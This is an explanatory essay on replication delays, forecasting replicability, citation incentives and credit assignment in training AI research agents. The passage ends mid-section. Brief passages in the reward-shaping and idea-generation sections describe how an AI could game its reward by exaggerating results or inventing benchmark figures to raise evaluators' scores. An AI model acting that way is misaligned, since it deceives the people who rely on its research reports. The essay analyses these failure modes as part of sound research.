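When the results came out, the oldest papers were about 17 years old and the newest were more than seven. Only 164 of the 3,900 papers, or 4.2%, had received a verdict. Even among the 1,500 papers the programme made eligible for replication, the share was 11%.

Much of this delay came from starting with old papers. Liu and colleagues, who worked on Replication Markets, expected results about a year after a claim was chosen. A funder who ordered a replication as soon as a paper appeared could therefore have an answer before most hiring or promotion decisions.

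An early answer is also more useful. In Good Science Project's *Back and Forth on the Value of Replication*, Jordan Dworkin notes that the average paper has received almost half its citations by its sixth year. Dworkin modelled the benefit of replicating a paper like an influential 2006 Alzheimer's study that was later suspected of fraud. The estimated return was 59 times the cost for a replication in year three, 39 times in year five and 9 times in year ten.

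The model assumes that a failed replication eventually cuts a paper's citations by 35%, which may be too optimistic. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) examined 228 papers that had failed to replicate and estimated an average decline of 14%. A smaller decline would lower all three returns, but an early replication would still have more citations left to prevent than a later one.

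### How well people and machines predict the result

SCORE also tested whether forecasts could give an answer sooner. Replication Markets used surveys and prediction markets, while repliCATS had small groups discuss each claim before giving estimates. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) puts the success rates of the two methods at 76% and 78%.

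Those are the best of several results for each method. In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, Mody and colleagues (2026) report median accuracies of 73% for Replication Markets and 68% for repliCATS. They checked the forecasts against only 37 replications, so chance alone could move either figure by about 15 percentage points. But Liu and colleagues report that prediction markets were also right about 73% of 104 earlier replications, so the forecasts were probably better than guesses.

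Three automated methods did worse. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) explains that these methods were designed to predict experts' opinions. They matched the general spread of those opinions to some extent, but could not tell claims that would replicate from those that would not.

In 2025 the Center for Open Science, the non-profit that coordinated SCORE's replications, opened a public competition for automated methods. Teams received the text of each claim, details of the paper and some key statistics, and had to estimate the probability that the claim would replicate. Answering 50% every time gives a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better.

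| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Gap in replication rate between the top-rated and bottom-rated fifths of claims, in percentage points | 4 | 45 | 32 |

The teams in round one had hundreds of outcomes from older replication projects to train on, yet all of them did worse than a constant prediction of 50%, according to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025). The organisers released the round-one outcomes before round two. *Predicting Replicability Challenge: Rounds 1 and 2* reports that every team then beat this baseline, including the eight that had failed to do so in round one, and that median accuracy rose from 51% to 63%.

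Round three, whose results the Center for Open Science published in August 2026, was a harder test because the claims came from a different project, on health behaviour. The models could still separate stronger claims from weaker ones, as 61% of the top-rated fifth replicated, compared with 29% of the bottom-rated fifth. But the claims they rated most highly replicated much less often than predicted. The organisers suggest that teams had got used to the higher replication rates of the first two rounds. Some of what the models learned in round two may therefore have been particular to SCORE.

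Each fifth of the 41 claims contains only about eight, so the drop from round two could be partly due to chance. The scores also overstate how well the teams predicted, because the comparison uses each team's best set of predictions, picked after the outcomes were known. The organisers want models to score below 0.20 consistently before anyone relies on them to evaluate research.

Human forecasts cannot replace testing either. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and outcomes, and concluded that readers learn much more from a replication than from a forecast.

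### Testing a few claims and paying more for each

A sponsor can run a lottery like Hanson's with replications instead of historians. The sponsor collects forecasts on every claim, but tests only a random few and pays only for forecasts on those. In a version Liu and colleagues describe, each claim has a 5% chance of being tested, so the sponsor multiplies each payment by 1/0.05, or 20, to keep the average reward the same as if every claim were tested.

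Suppose the sponsor would normally pay $10 minus $10 times the Brier penalty. A forecaster who honestly gives a claim a 70% chance would earn $9.10 if it replicates and $5.10 if it fails, or $7.90 on average. With random testing, the forecaster earns $182 or $102 if the claim is tested and nothing if it isn't:

0.05 × (0.7 × $182 + 0.3 × $102) = $7.90

The average has not changed, but the standard deviation has risen from $1.83 to about $35. A forecaster who judges ten claims has a 60% chance of receiving nothing.

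The extra noise also makes skill harder to recognise. Someone who always answers 50% earns $7.50 a claim, only 40 cents less than the informed forecaster. If every claim is like this one, the informed forecaster's expected lead reaches two standard deviations after about 84 claims when all are tested, and after about 1,750 when only 5% are. Both cases require more than 80 replications, so random testing does not reduce the number needed to judge a forecaster. Its advantage is that the same replications can give forecasters a reason to work on thousands of other claims.

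*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that a sponsor who always tests the most doubtful claims can reward dishonesty. Suppose the sponsor will test whichever of two claims has the lower forecast. A forecaster is 90% sure that claim A will replicate and has no idea about claim B. If the forecaster reports honestly, the sponsor tests B and pays $7.50 on average. If the forecaster reports 91% for B instead, the sponsor tests A and pays $9.10 on average, with no penalty for the false report because B is never tested.

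The sponsor can fix this by giving both claims some chance of being tested and dividing each payment by that chance. An honest forecaster then expects $16.60 for the two claims together, however likely each one is to be tested. Reporting 91% for B would lower that to about $14.90. The sponsor can still test doubtful claims more often, as long as every claim has some chance of being tested.

This arithmetic requires the sponsor to know each study's true chance of being tested, which is difficult in practice. SCORE chose its eligible papers largely at random, but then had to find research teams with the skills and money to replicate them. Psychology made up about 25% of the eligible papers and 35% of the completed replications. If an easy online experiment really has a 10% chance of being tested and a long field study has 1%, multiplying both payments by 20 makes the experiment worth ten times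 as much to a forecaster as the field study. Forecasters who realise this will neglect the studies that are hardest to check.

Random testing also does nothing to shorten the wait for results, which is why Replication Markets used surrogate scoring as well.

### Citations of claims that fail

A university can't count citations instead of running replications, because reliable papers don't appear to attract more citations. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) examined 80 papers from three replication projects in psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that succeeded, or about 16 more a year. The gap persisted after the failures became public, and only 12% of later citations of the failed papers acknowledged the failure.

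Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that journals apply lower standards to interesting results. In support, they note that papers experts had expected not to replicate were also cited more. They could not test this explanation directly.

The size of the gap is doubtful. A 2024 blog post that takes its title from the study, *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, quotes Carol Ting's objection that the analysis sorts papers into two groups by whether one replication was statistically significant, although a true claim can miss that threshold. When Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used the size of the replicated effect instead, the link with citations was weaker and could have been due to chance. An earlier analysis on Ruben Arslan's website, *Revised: Are studies that replicate cited more?* (2019), found no association in about 99 papers from the psychology project, more than twice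 as many as Serra-Garcia and Gneezy took from it. It is therefore safer to conclude that citations are a poor predictor of replicability than that less replicable papers are cited more.

Researchers also disagree about what happens to citations after a failed replication. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* found little sign that citations changed in 95 psychology replications, whereas Clark and colleagues found their 14% decline in a larger sample of failures. A decline of that size would be easy to miss in a small sample. Even if it is typical, researchers keep most of the citations and credit for a discredited paper.

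### Quicker checks on reliability

If a paper's authors have shared their data, rerunning the original analysis is usually quicker than collecting new data. SCORE found data for only 24% of the 600 papers it checked. When researchers reran the analyses in 143 papers, 74% gave at least approximately the same result.

But passing this check is weak evidence that a claim will hold in new data. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo et al., 2026) compared replication, rerunning the same analysis, and trying other reasonable analyses of the same data. The pairwise correlations were 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23. Economics had the lowest replication rate of any discipline (43%) but one of the highest success rates for rerun analyses (70%). Education had the highest replication rate (63%) and the lowest success rate for rerun analyses (25%). The samples within each discipline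 were small, so the rankings may be wrong, but a funder has no good reason to treat one check as a proxy for another. Other possible signs of credibility were even less informative, with a median absolute correlation of 0.08.

### Would researchers choose safe, obvious claims?

Suppose a university pays $10,000 for every claim that replicates. A researcher can expect $9,500 from an obvious idea that is 95% likely to replicate, but only $3,000 from a surprising one with a 30% chance. The researcher then has a reason to drop the surprising idea, even though it might be worth twenty times as much if true. Tyner and colleagues accept that nobody knows the best replication rate, since a field that explores unlikely ideas should expect many failures and an occasional large success.

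The university could instead divide the payment by the probability that forecasters gave the idea before the study began. The obvious claim would then earn $10,526 if it replicated and the surprising one $33,333, so each would be worth $10,000 on average. That removes the advantage of safe claims for researchers who can afford the risk, but it removes any penalty for nonsense too. A false claim has about a 2.5% chance of passing the usual test by luck. If forecasters gave it that probability, it would earn $400,000 if it passed, so it would also be worth $10,000 on average.

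Someone therefore has to decide which claims are worth testing. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* simulates a rule under which scientists mainly replicate findings in the top tenth by citations. Obvious claims and nonsense would seldom qualify, because few people would cite them. But the rule gives researchers another reason to buy citations, and a valuable paper that nobody cites for thirty years would go untested for that long.

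## Why does credit assignment break down for AI research agents over long horizons?

Training an AI research agent on verdicts that arrive twenty years after it completes each project would be very hard, even if every verdict were trustworthy. A project involves thousands of decisions, and one verdict at the end does not show which of them made it succeed or fail.

### Learning from a single score

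Developers usually train agents with some form of policy gradient. The policy is the set of probabilities with which a model chooses its next action, and training adjusts those probabilities in three steps:

1. The model attempts a task, choosing each action at random according to its current probabilities.
2. The attempt earns a return, which is the sum of its rewards. For a research task, this may just be 1 for success and 0 for failure.
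3. If the return is above a baseline, the training procedure makes every action in the attempt more likely. If it is below the baseline, every action becomes less likely. The size of the change is proportional to the gap.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models. A common method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times and credits every action with its attempt's return minus the average return. If one attempt in four succeeds, the average is 0.25, so every action in the successful attempt gets a credit of 0.75 and every action in the other three gets −0.25. A useless step in a successful proof therefore gets as much credit as the key idea, and training makes the model less likely to repeat a good idea from a failed attempt.

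Errors in credit assignment average out if the model makes enough attempts, because good ideas appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones. According to Zhang, this works reasonably well for maths problems that a model answers in one go, using up to about 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Agents take many turns, each followed by a response from a tool or a website. In one set of software tasks, they averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Some agents trained only on a final score ended up repeating the same safe actions.

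A pass-or-fail verdict also carries at most one bit of information, however long the project took, as Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) points out. It carries a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. If 5% of projects succeed, as with the promising medical discoveries from around 1980, the average verdict carries about 0.29 bits. A score for partial success can carry more, and one bit about whether a project worked may be more useful than many bits of careless internet text. But an agent that gets one verdict per month-long project will learn slowly from verdicts alone.

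### Discounting by the step

Many training methods multiply a reward by a discount factor once for each step between an action and the reward. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, of its value. Training therefore favors a reward of 0.001 now over a reward of 1 after 1,000 steps, and gives the agent almost no incentive to do work that leads to success only much later.

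An agent's discount factor applies to steps, whereas human researchers discount by the year. An agent may take 1,000 steps in an afternoon and none during the twenty years before its work is judged. A developer can therefore assign the eventual reward to the last step without discounting for the wait. The developer can also set the factor to 1, as Samanta, Efroni and colleagues (2026) did in *Learning What to Investigate Next*, a study of research agents at Meta. Early decisions then get full credit for a late success, but they also get credit and blame for everything that happened in between.

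### How many outcomes it takes

Imagine that a project's value is the sum of N independent decisions, and that each adds a random amount with standard deviation s. The developer wants to know whether one particular choice, such as running a control experiment, raises the value by 0.1s. Half of n projects include the control experiment and half don't. The difference between the two groups' average values has a standard error of 2s√(N/n). For the effect to be two standard errors in size,

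0.1s = 2 × 2s√(N/n), so n = 16N / 0.01

The developer needs 16,000 outcomes if each project involves 10 decisions, and 1.6 million if each involves 1,000. Even with that many outcomes, a real effect of this size would reach the two-standard-error threshold only about half the time.

Agents can work in parallel, so the developer would not have to wait twenty years for each outcome in turn. Running 1.6 million projects would cost $320 million at about $200 each, the average computing cost of OpenAI's ten advances in mathematics and computer science. Judging them would cost far more, reaching $32 billion if each needed a $20,000 study by historians. Citation databases already contain many millions of old papers, but they do not record the decisions behind the research.

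The calculation is pessimistic in some ways. The same 1.6 million outcomes can provide evidence about all 1,000 decisions at once, and a policy gradient can make progress from many weak tendencies even if none is firmly established. Some decisions also matter much more than others. If the control experiment raised the value by a full s, 16,000 outcomes would be enough. Zhang notes that training noise has no fixed relationship to task length, since it also depends on the baseline and on how decisions are related.

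One method, CARL, updates a model only at the points where it was most uncertain what to do. Zhang reports that CARL matched full training with 72% fewer updates. That fits the idea that a few decisions matter most, although a model's uncertainty about a decision doesn't always reflect how much the decision matters.

### The model is gone before the verdict

Alain Aspect could have learned from the praise his 1982 experiment later received, but an AI model rarely stays in use long enough to learn from a delayed verdict on its research. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). At that pace, the company would release about 120 more models before a verdict on the first model's work arrived twenty years later.

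The developer could keep records of the old model's projects and use them to train its successor. But a policy gradient estimates how well the current model's choices work out, and the records contain another model's choices. The standard correction weights each record by the probability that the new model would have made the same choices, divided by the probability that the old model would have. Over a long project these weights become extreme. If the new model is 1% more likely than the old one to make each of 1,000 choices, the record's weight is about 21,000. If it is 1% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004, so the first record would count nearly 500 million times as much as the second.

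Developers usually avoid this by weighting each token separately and ignoring updates that would move its probability too far. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) used maths problems to test how old the training data could get. Standard training collects new answers after about 4 updates to the model, but they waited for 1,024. The model stopped improving early under the usual limits on the token weights. When they loosened those limits, it learned quickly at first, and then its accuracy collapsed.

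Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to low-scoring answers containing a token that the current model had become very unlikely to produce. Training kept adjusting the tokens after it, even though they belonged to a line of reasoning the model would no longer follow. When the researchers dropped such answers, the method matched or beat standard training on four of five models and took about a third less time.

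Other experiments found less tolerance for old data. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), accuracy fell for every algorithm when the number of updates per batch of answers rose from 4 to 16. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), runs with different random seeds all collapsed at the same batch, so chance is an unlikely explanation. All three studies used data from earlier in the same model's training. A model from 2046 would differ much more from its 2026 predecessor, and the tools used in the old records might no longer exist.

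A new model can also read old records without being trained on them. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) let five agents carry code and notes between related research tasks. On average, they found stronger solutions sooner. But some agents stuck too closely to earlier ideas or searched poorly afterwards, which could eliminate the gain. Only Sonnet 4.6 kept a substantial advantage under stricter controls. These records were useful because experiments had quickly shown which ideas worked, but the record of a project from last month can't show its long-term value.

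### Research tasks that take hours

Agents have improved rapidly at research tasks with quick feedback. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. According to Infobae, OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated.

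Success fell more slowly with task length than it would if errors simply accumulated. If a six-hour task were two three-hour tasks in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success, agents would complete only 21% of the six-hour tasks (0.46 × 0.46). The longer tasks may have been easier in other ways, or the agents may have noticed and repaired some of their mistakes.

The kind of task mattered at least as much. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of those to write code for the systems that run finished models. Someone can check both kinds of work within hours or days, but it takes longer to learn whether a research idea was worth pursuing. OpenAI's researchers said agents still lacked "research taste". Researchers working on the first stage of training credited people with every central idea in GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some described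 developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one credited it with key insights. So long-horizon training may not be the only way for agents to acquire judgement, since they can pick some up from human writing and short tasks.

### Dividing credit among papers

Research projects also build on one another. For example, papers A and B might be worth 60 together and 100 with paper C, while every other combination is worth nothing. A paper's Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is the average value it adds across every order in which the papers could be added one at a time.

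| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| B, C, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 43.3 | 43.3 | 13.3 |

The averages add up to 100, apart from rounding. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) explains that this is the only fair division in which contributors who add the same get the same, those who add nothing get nothing, and the shares add up to the total.

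A simpler rule would pay for each paper what the world would lose without it. That loss is 100 for A, 100 for B and 40 for C, so a funder would owe 240 for work worth 100. But the Shapley value can discourage useful work. Once A and B exist, C adds 40. If C costs 20 to produce, it is worth producing, but its Shapley share of 13.3 would not cover the cost. An AI developer has more freedom than a funder because training rewards don't have to fit a budget, so the developer can reward an agent for the full 40.

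Under either rule, a paper's correct share of the credit keeps changing. A and B had 30 each until C raised their shares to 43.3. Shares can also fall, as they would for A if someone wrote, instead of C, a paper D that can do everything A does. A and B would still be worth 60 together, and so would D and B. B's share would rise to 40, while A and D would get 10 each. A would lose two thirds of its credit even though nobody had found anything wrong with it. A developer who had trained an agent on A's earlier share would have rewarded it too much.

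Calculating Shapley values also requires the value of every combination of papers. Twenty papers have more than a million combinations, so in practice people estimate Shapley values from a random sample. A harder problem is that most combinations never existed, and nobody can, for example, rerun the history of quantum physics without John Clauser's experiment.

At least on short tasks, developers can rerun a team of AI agents without one of its members to estimate what that member contributed. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes SHARP, a method for training teams that combines a shared reward for correct answers, a Shapley-based reward for each agent, and a reward for using tools well. Zhang reports average improvements of 23.7% over single agents and 14.1% over other teams. Those figures do not separate the effect of the Shapley-based reward from that of the other two.

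Credit is also hard to divide within one project. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), which describes a multi-agent system for mathematical research, notes that a successful result does not reveal which strategies, critiques or revisions were responsible. The paper suggests comparing attempts that shared the same starting material but ended differently.

### Estimating value along the way

A developer can train a second model, called a critic, to estimate the expected final return from each point in a project. Each decision then receives credit equal to the change in that estimate. If an experiment fails but rules out a plausible wrong hypothesis, the estimated chance of success might rise from 20% to 35%, and the decision to run the experiment would immediately receive 15 percentage points of credit.

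The critic can learn these estimates through temporal difference learning, which adjusts each estimate towards the next one, so information about the final result moves back one step at a time. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved in *RUDDER* that the number of updates needed to correct the estimates can grow exponentially with the length of the delay in steps. The alternative is to average the final returns of many complete attempts, which brings back the noise.

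RUDDER instead trains a network on complete attempts to predict the final return at each step. The change in the prediction then becomes that step's reward. Suppose the prediction rises from 20 to 70 after a good choice, falls to 60 after a poor one, and ends at the true return of 100. The steps receive 50, −10 and 40, on top of the initial 20. This keeps each attempt's total reward the same, so the best policy does not change. RUDDER learned exponentially faster than temporal difference methods on artificial tasks with delayed rewards, and it improved scores on Atari games, especially those with late rewards.

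Newer methods apply the same idea to language-model agents. SPA-RL trains a small network to estimate an agent's progress and rewards each increase. IGPO rewards the change in the logarithm of the estimated chance of success, so going from 10% to 20% earns as much as going from 40% to 80%. AgentPRM uses temporal difference learning and, according to Zhang, needed about one eighth as much data as a method that repeatedly replayed tasks from intermediate points.

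All of these methods need finished attempts with known outcomes. An Atari game ends in minutes, but a network that predicts twenty-year outcomes would have to learn from projects that began at least twenty years ago. Humans did that research and kept few records of their decisions.

### Training an agent to choose the next investigation

Samanta and colleagues applied a critic to research itself. In their system, one model reads the record of a project and decides what to investigate next, and another investigates it. Training changes only the first model, and each of its decisions gets a single credit, however long the investigation takes. The reward is any improvement in the best score so far on a quick proxy test. A separate final test, which the agent never sees during the project, measures the quality of the finished work.

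The full method, with one model acting as both critic and decision-maker, had mixed results on the final test. After training on 100 attempts at each kind of task, the number of problems solved out of 100 rose from 50 to 60 for finding formulas that fit data, and from 8 to 10 for discovering physical laws. Both gains are small enough that they could be luck. The number solved fell from 76 to 48 for working out which variables in a dataset cause others, a drop that is hard to explain by chance.

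The same method also did worse on the causal task, solving 56, when its reward was success on the final test, so the proxy was not the only problem. A version trained on three other kinds of task solved 84, though its critic had been trained on the causal task as well.

Samanta and colleagues found that a critic trained first on other kinds of task forecast progress on a new kind better than a critic without that training, both before seeing any examples of the new kind and after seeing five. A developer might therefore train a critic in fields where results arrive quickly and use it in slower ones. But the experiments covered only computer tasks with numerical scores, so they offer little evidence that the critic could recognise work that would matter decades later.

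### Rewarding single steps

A developer can score each step instead of estimating the value of a whole situation. In mathematics, a program can have the model finish a solution several times from each line and count how often it reaches the right answer. If 8 of 10 continuations starting just before a line succeed, but only 2 of 10 starting just after it do, that line was probably a mistake.

Judging a choice by trying its alternatives requires returning to the same point and getting a quick result from each continuation. Agents often can't do either, because a website may have changed since the first visit and repeating a laboratory experiment takes time and money. Some methods therefore use a language model to predict what would have happened after a different choice. Zhang warns that these predictions are the model's own estimates and need to be checked against real alternatives.

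Sometimes it is impossible to tell from the records whether an action helped. Suppose an agent runs an extra check only on days when a server is working, every project succeeds, and nobody records whether the server was working. The projects on those days may have needed the check to succeed, or they may have succeeded anyway, and running the check on the other days would have ruined those projects. Both possibilities fit the same records, so collecting more records of this kind would not help. Zhang gives a formal version of this argument. The problem is a serious obstacle to learning from archives of old research.

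For tasks such as writing a research report, a judge can score steps against a checklist. *Dr.Credit* (2026) rewards an agent whenever a search adds evidence for an item on the list, and keeps a history so that repeated evidence does not earn full credit again. A checklist gives quick feedback, but someone has to know in advance what good work contains.

Other methods avoid a judge by comparing an agent's own attempts. GiGPO finds points where several attempts reached the same situation and compares what happened next. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole attempt with credit for single steps, based on the probability the model assigned to its own response. Its method had the highest average success rate of those compared on simulated household tasks and online shopping.

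These gains are hard to compare because the studies use different models, tasks and amounts of compute. Zhang checked 42 papers in detail and found that only 10 reported repeating their training runs, so luck may explain some of the improvements. The tests also typically involved 5 to 30 turns. Zhang lists research agents that work for several days as an open problem, and even these agents would finish long before anyone knew the lasting value of their work.

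### Paying for changes in a forecast

A developer can also add rewards along the way without changing which policy is best. This method, potential-based shaping, gives each state of a project a score, Φ, called its potential. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) credits it to a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. The extra reward for each step is

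γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 1 and the potential is a forecast of the project's final value, the agent earns every rise in the forecast and pays for every fall. At the end the potential returns to zero and the agent receives the actual outcome.

In this example, the first forecast is 10, a promising result raises it to 40, a failed check lowers it to 25, and the project turns out to be worthless.

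| Event | Forecast or outcome | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | |
| Promising result | 40 | +30 |
| Failed check | 25 | −15 |
| Final outcome | 0 | −25 |
| Total | | −10 |

The total reward is always the outcome minus the first forecast. If the project had turned out to be worth 100, the last reward would have been +75 and the total 90. Errors in the forecasts in between cancel, so they affect when the agent is rewarded but not the total.

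When an agent is rewarded for changes in a project's forecast value, forecasting errors cancel only if a final reward corrects the last forecast to match the actual outcome. Suppose the forecast rises from 10 to 40, then falls to 25, and the project proves worthless. Without a final correction of −25, the agent keeps a net reward of +15. If it raised the forecast to 40 by exaggerating a result, the training has rewarded exaggeration. The final correction is likely to be missed when the outcome takes twenty years to learn, because the model that received the +30 will no longer be in use. Applying the −25 to its successor would mean training on old records.

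The reward scheme that Samanta and colleagues used has a related weakness. Its rewards also add up to the final score minus the first one, but they track the best score so far, which can never fall. If the quick test overrates a result, no later reward can subtract the excess.

*Length Value Model* (2026) lists further conditions for shaping. The ordinary and extra rewards must use the same discount factor, and the potential must stay fixed while the agent trains. This means a forecast can change as a project produces evidence, but the rule that turns evidence into forecasts must stay fixed. Over twenty years, a developer would surely want to improve that rule.

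Arjona-Medina and colleagues add that learning can still be exponentially slow, because shaping leaves the original delayed reward in place. This matters less as the forecasts improve, because the early rewards then carry most of the information. But if the outcome never arrives, the agent learns only to raise the forecast, so a developer who uses predicted citations as the reward has to assume that raising them also improves the research.

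## What happens when AI systems are trained on predicted impact?

To avoid waiting twenty years to reward a good research idea, developers can use papers that have already had time to collect citations. They train one AI model, called a reward model, to predict which of these papers were cited most. Its predictions then serve as an immediate reward for training a second model to propose ideas. Several groups tried this in 2026. Their reward models learned to predict citations fairly well, but it is much less clear that the ideas they rewarded were better.

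### Learning from pairs of papers

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) call their version of the method reinforcement learning from community feedback. They started with 2.1 million papers posted through 2024 on arXiv, an open archive of research papers. They paired papers from the same narrow field and about the same date, and kept a pair only if the more cited paper led by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own citation count. This left 720,341 pairs, about 83% of them from physics.

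The judge is a language model that reads both papers' titles, abstracts and dates, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which one has more citations. The reward is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and a policy gradient makes the reasoning behind correct predictions more likely.

The main test used 1,000 pairs with wider citation gaps, which made the right answer easier to find. A judge had to pick the correct paper in both presentation orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The most accurate judge, with 30 billion parameters, scored 82.7%, up from 69.7% before training. On 904 pairs from 2025, later than any it had trained on, it scored 83.1%, up from 71.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test without any of this training, and a difference of 1.1 points on 1,000 pairs could easily be chance. A strong general model can therefore predict citations about as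 well as a smaller model trained for the task.

The second model reads a highly cited paper from 2025 and proposes eight follow-up ideas, each with a title and an abstract. A smaller version of the judge then compares every pair of ideas, 28 in all. Each idea's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins, so an idea that wins five gets about 0.71.

Three other language models then compared ideas from before and after training. By majority vote, they preferred the trained 30-billion-parameter model's idea for 81.5% of test papers. They preferred it for 73.0% when the judge supplying the rewards had not been trained on citations. Two equally good models would each win 50% of the time, so roughly three quarters of the gain did not depend on training the judge on citations.

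### Unlimited years and short labels

Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as all the citations it can expect to receive:

I(p) = lim (N → ∞) Σ E[cₜ(p)], summed from year 1 to year N

Here cₜ(p) is the number of new citations paper p receives in year t, and E is the expected value. If two papers' totals both grow without limit, the definition compares them by the difference between the totals. No fixed number of early years can settle that comparison, because a paper that gains citations slowly at first may overtake the other later.

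The labels used for training and testing cover much less time. For papers from 2025, Tong and colleagues used citation counts from July 22, 2026, when the papers were roughly 7 to 19 months old. The time earlier papers had to collect citations ranged from less than two years for those from late 2024 to decades for those from the 1990s.

Suppose paper A gets 40 citations in its first 18 months and 60 in total, while paper B gets 4 in its first 18 months and 400 over 30 years. B has more impact by the definition, but a label assigned after 18 months ranks A higher. A judge that correctly predicts B will have more impact gets no reward, and training makes it less likely to choose such a paper again. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss papers with delayed recognition, and suggest modelling how citations build up over time. A developer could train only on papers at least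 thirty years old, but the judge would learn what made papers succeed in the 1990s.

### Five levels of impact

In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) object that Tong's judge compares papers with different aims, so it can do well by relying on how popular a topic is or how an abstract presents its results. They used a language model to extract a research goal and an idea, but not the results, from each of about 100,000 computer science papers from 2010 to 2024. They then sorted the papers into five levels by citations per year, with boundaries at about 0.3, 5, 15 and 40. They trained the judge on half the papers and the idea generator on the other half, to make it harder for the generator to earn rewards by repeating ideas from the judge's training data.

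The judge chose the exact level 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing, and came within one level 90.6% of the time. Some of this accuracy may come from recognising popular goals, since each paper supplied only one goal and one idea. Recognising popular goals matters less in training, where the generator writes four ideas for the same goal and learns from the differences between the judge's scores. Training therefore depends on how well the judge ranks those four ideas, which the 48.0% doesn't measure.

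Averaging citations over a paper's lifetime also hides late recognition. A paper from 2010 with no citations for eleven years and 20 a year for the next five would average 6.25 citations a year, which would put it in the middle level, although its current rate belongs in the second-highest.

Kale and colleagues evaluated the generator by giving three OpenAI models a research goal, the real paper's idea and a generated idea, then asking each whether the generated idea was impactful relative to the real one. Over 7,472 goals, the share of generated ideas that a majority of the three models judged impactful rose from 30.66% for the original generator to 51.66% after reinforcement learning. Training the generator only to imitate the real papers' ideas lowered that share to 26.61%.

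Reinforcement learning improved the ideas' ratings from all the evaluators, but those ratings differed widely. GPT-5.1 rated 19.9% of the trained model's ideas as impactful, while GPT-4.1 rated 81.8% as impactful. The 51.66% figure therefore does not estimate how many ideas would succeed if tried.

One of the winning ideas was a system for detecting fake faces, such as photographs held up to a camera. According to its description, the system achieved the best results so far on two benchmarks with far fewer labelled examples than usual, but nobody had built it. The competing ideas, from the original model and the imitation-trained one, included no benchmark results. Kale and colleagues attribute the win to the idea's more detailed design, and they may be right. But an evaluator that sees only a description cannot distinguish invented results from real ones, so a generator may learn to invent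 results for a higher score.

### A reviewer rewarded for foreseeing citations

The same approach can train an AI reviewer. Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, first trained a language model to imitate human reviews of AI papers, then rewarded it for ratings that matched later citations. For a paper with c citations and a rating r from 1 to 10, the reward is

R = 10 − 1.8 × |r − min(10, c/5)|, plus 4 if c is above 150 and r is at least 7

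A paper with 20 citations has a target rating of 4. Rating it 4 earns a reward of 10, and rating it 7 earns 4.6. A paper with 200 citations has a target of 10. Rating it 6 earns only 2.8, but rating it 7 earns 8.6 because that rating also gets the bonus. The formula doesn't adjust for field, so 50 citations justify the top rating in both crowded and tiny fields. It also counts only citations from the first two years after publication.

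Rasool and colleagues tested the model on 2,365 papers that one conference had rejected and another venue later published. Among the 1,000 most cited, the model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.776 with citations, compared with 0.492 for the original reviewers' ratings. Among the most cited 12% of the full set, the model rated 10.2% of papers at least 7, while the reviewers rated 1.8% that high.

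The second comparison is unfair to the reviewers because it includes only papers they had helped to reject. A fair test would also include the papers they accepted and count the weak papers that the model rated highly. Even though the comparison favours the model, it missed about nine in ten of the most cited papers. Its training data may also have included some of them. MMBench, its best-known success, was submitted to a 2024 conference, and the underlying language model came out that year.

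### Testing ideas against later papers

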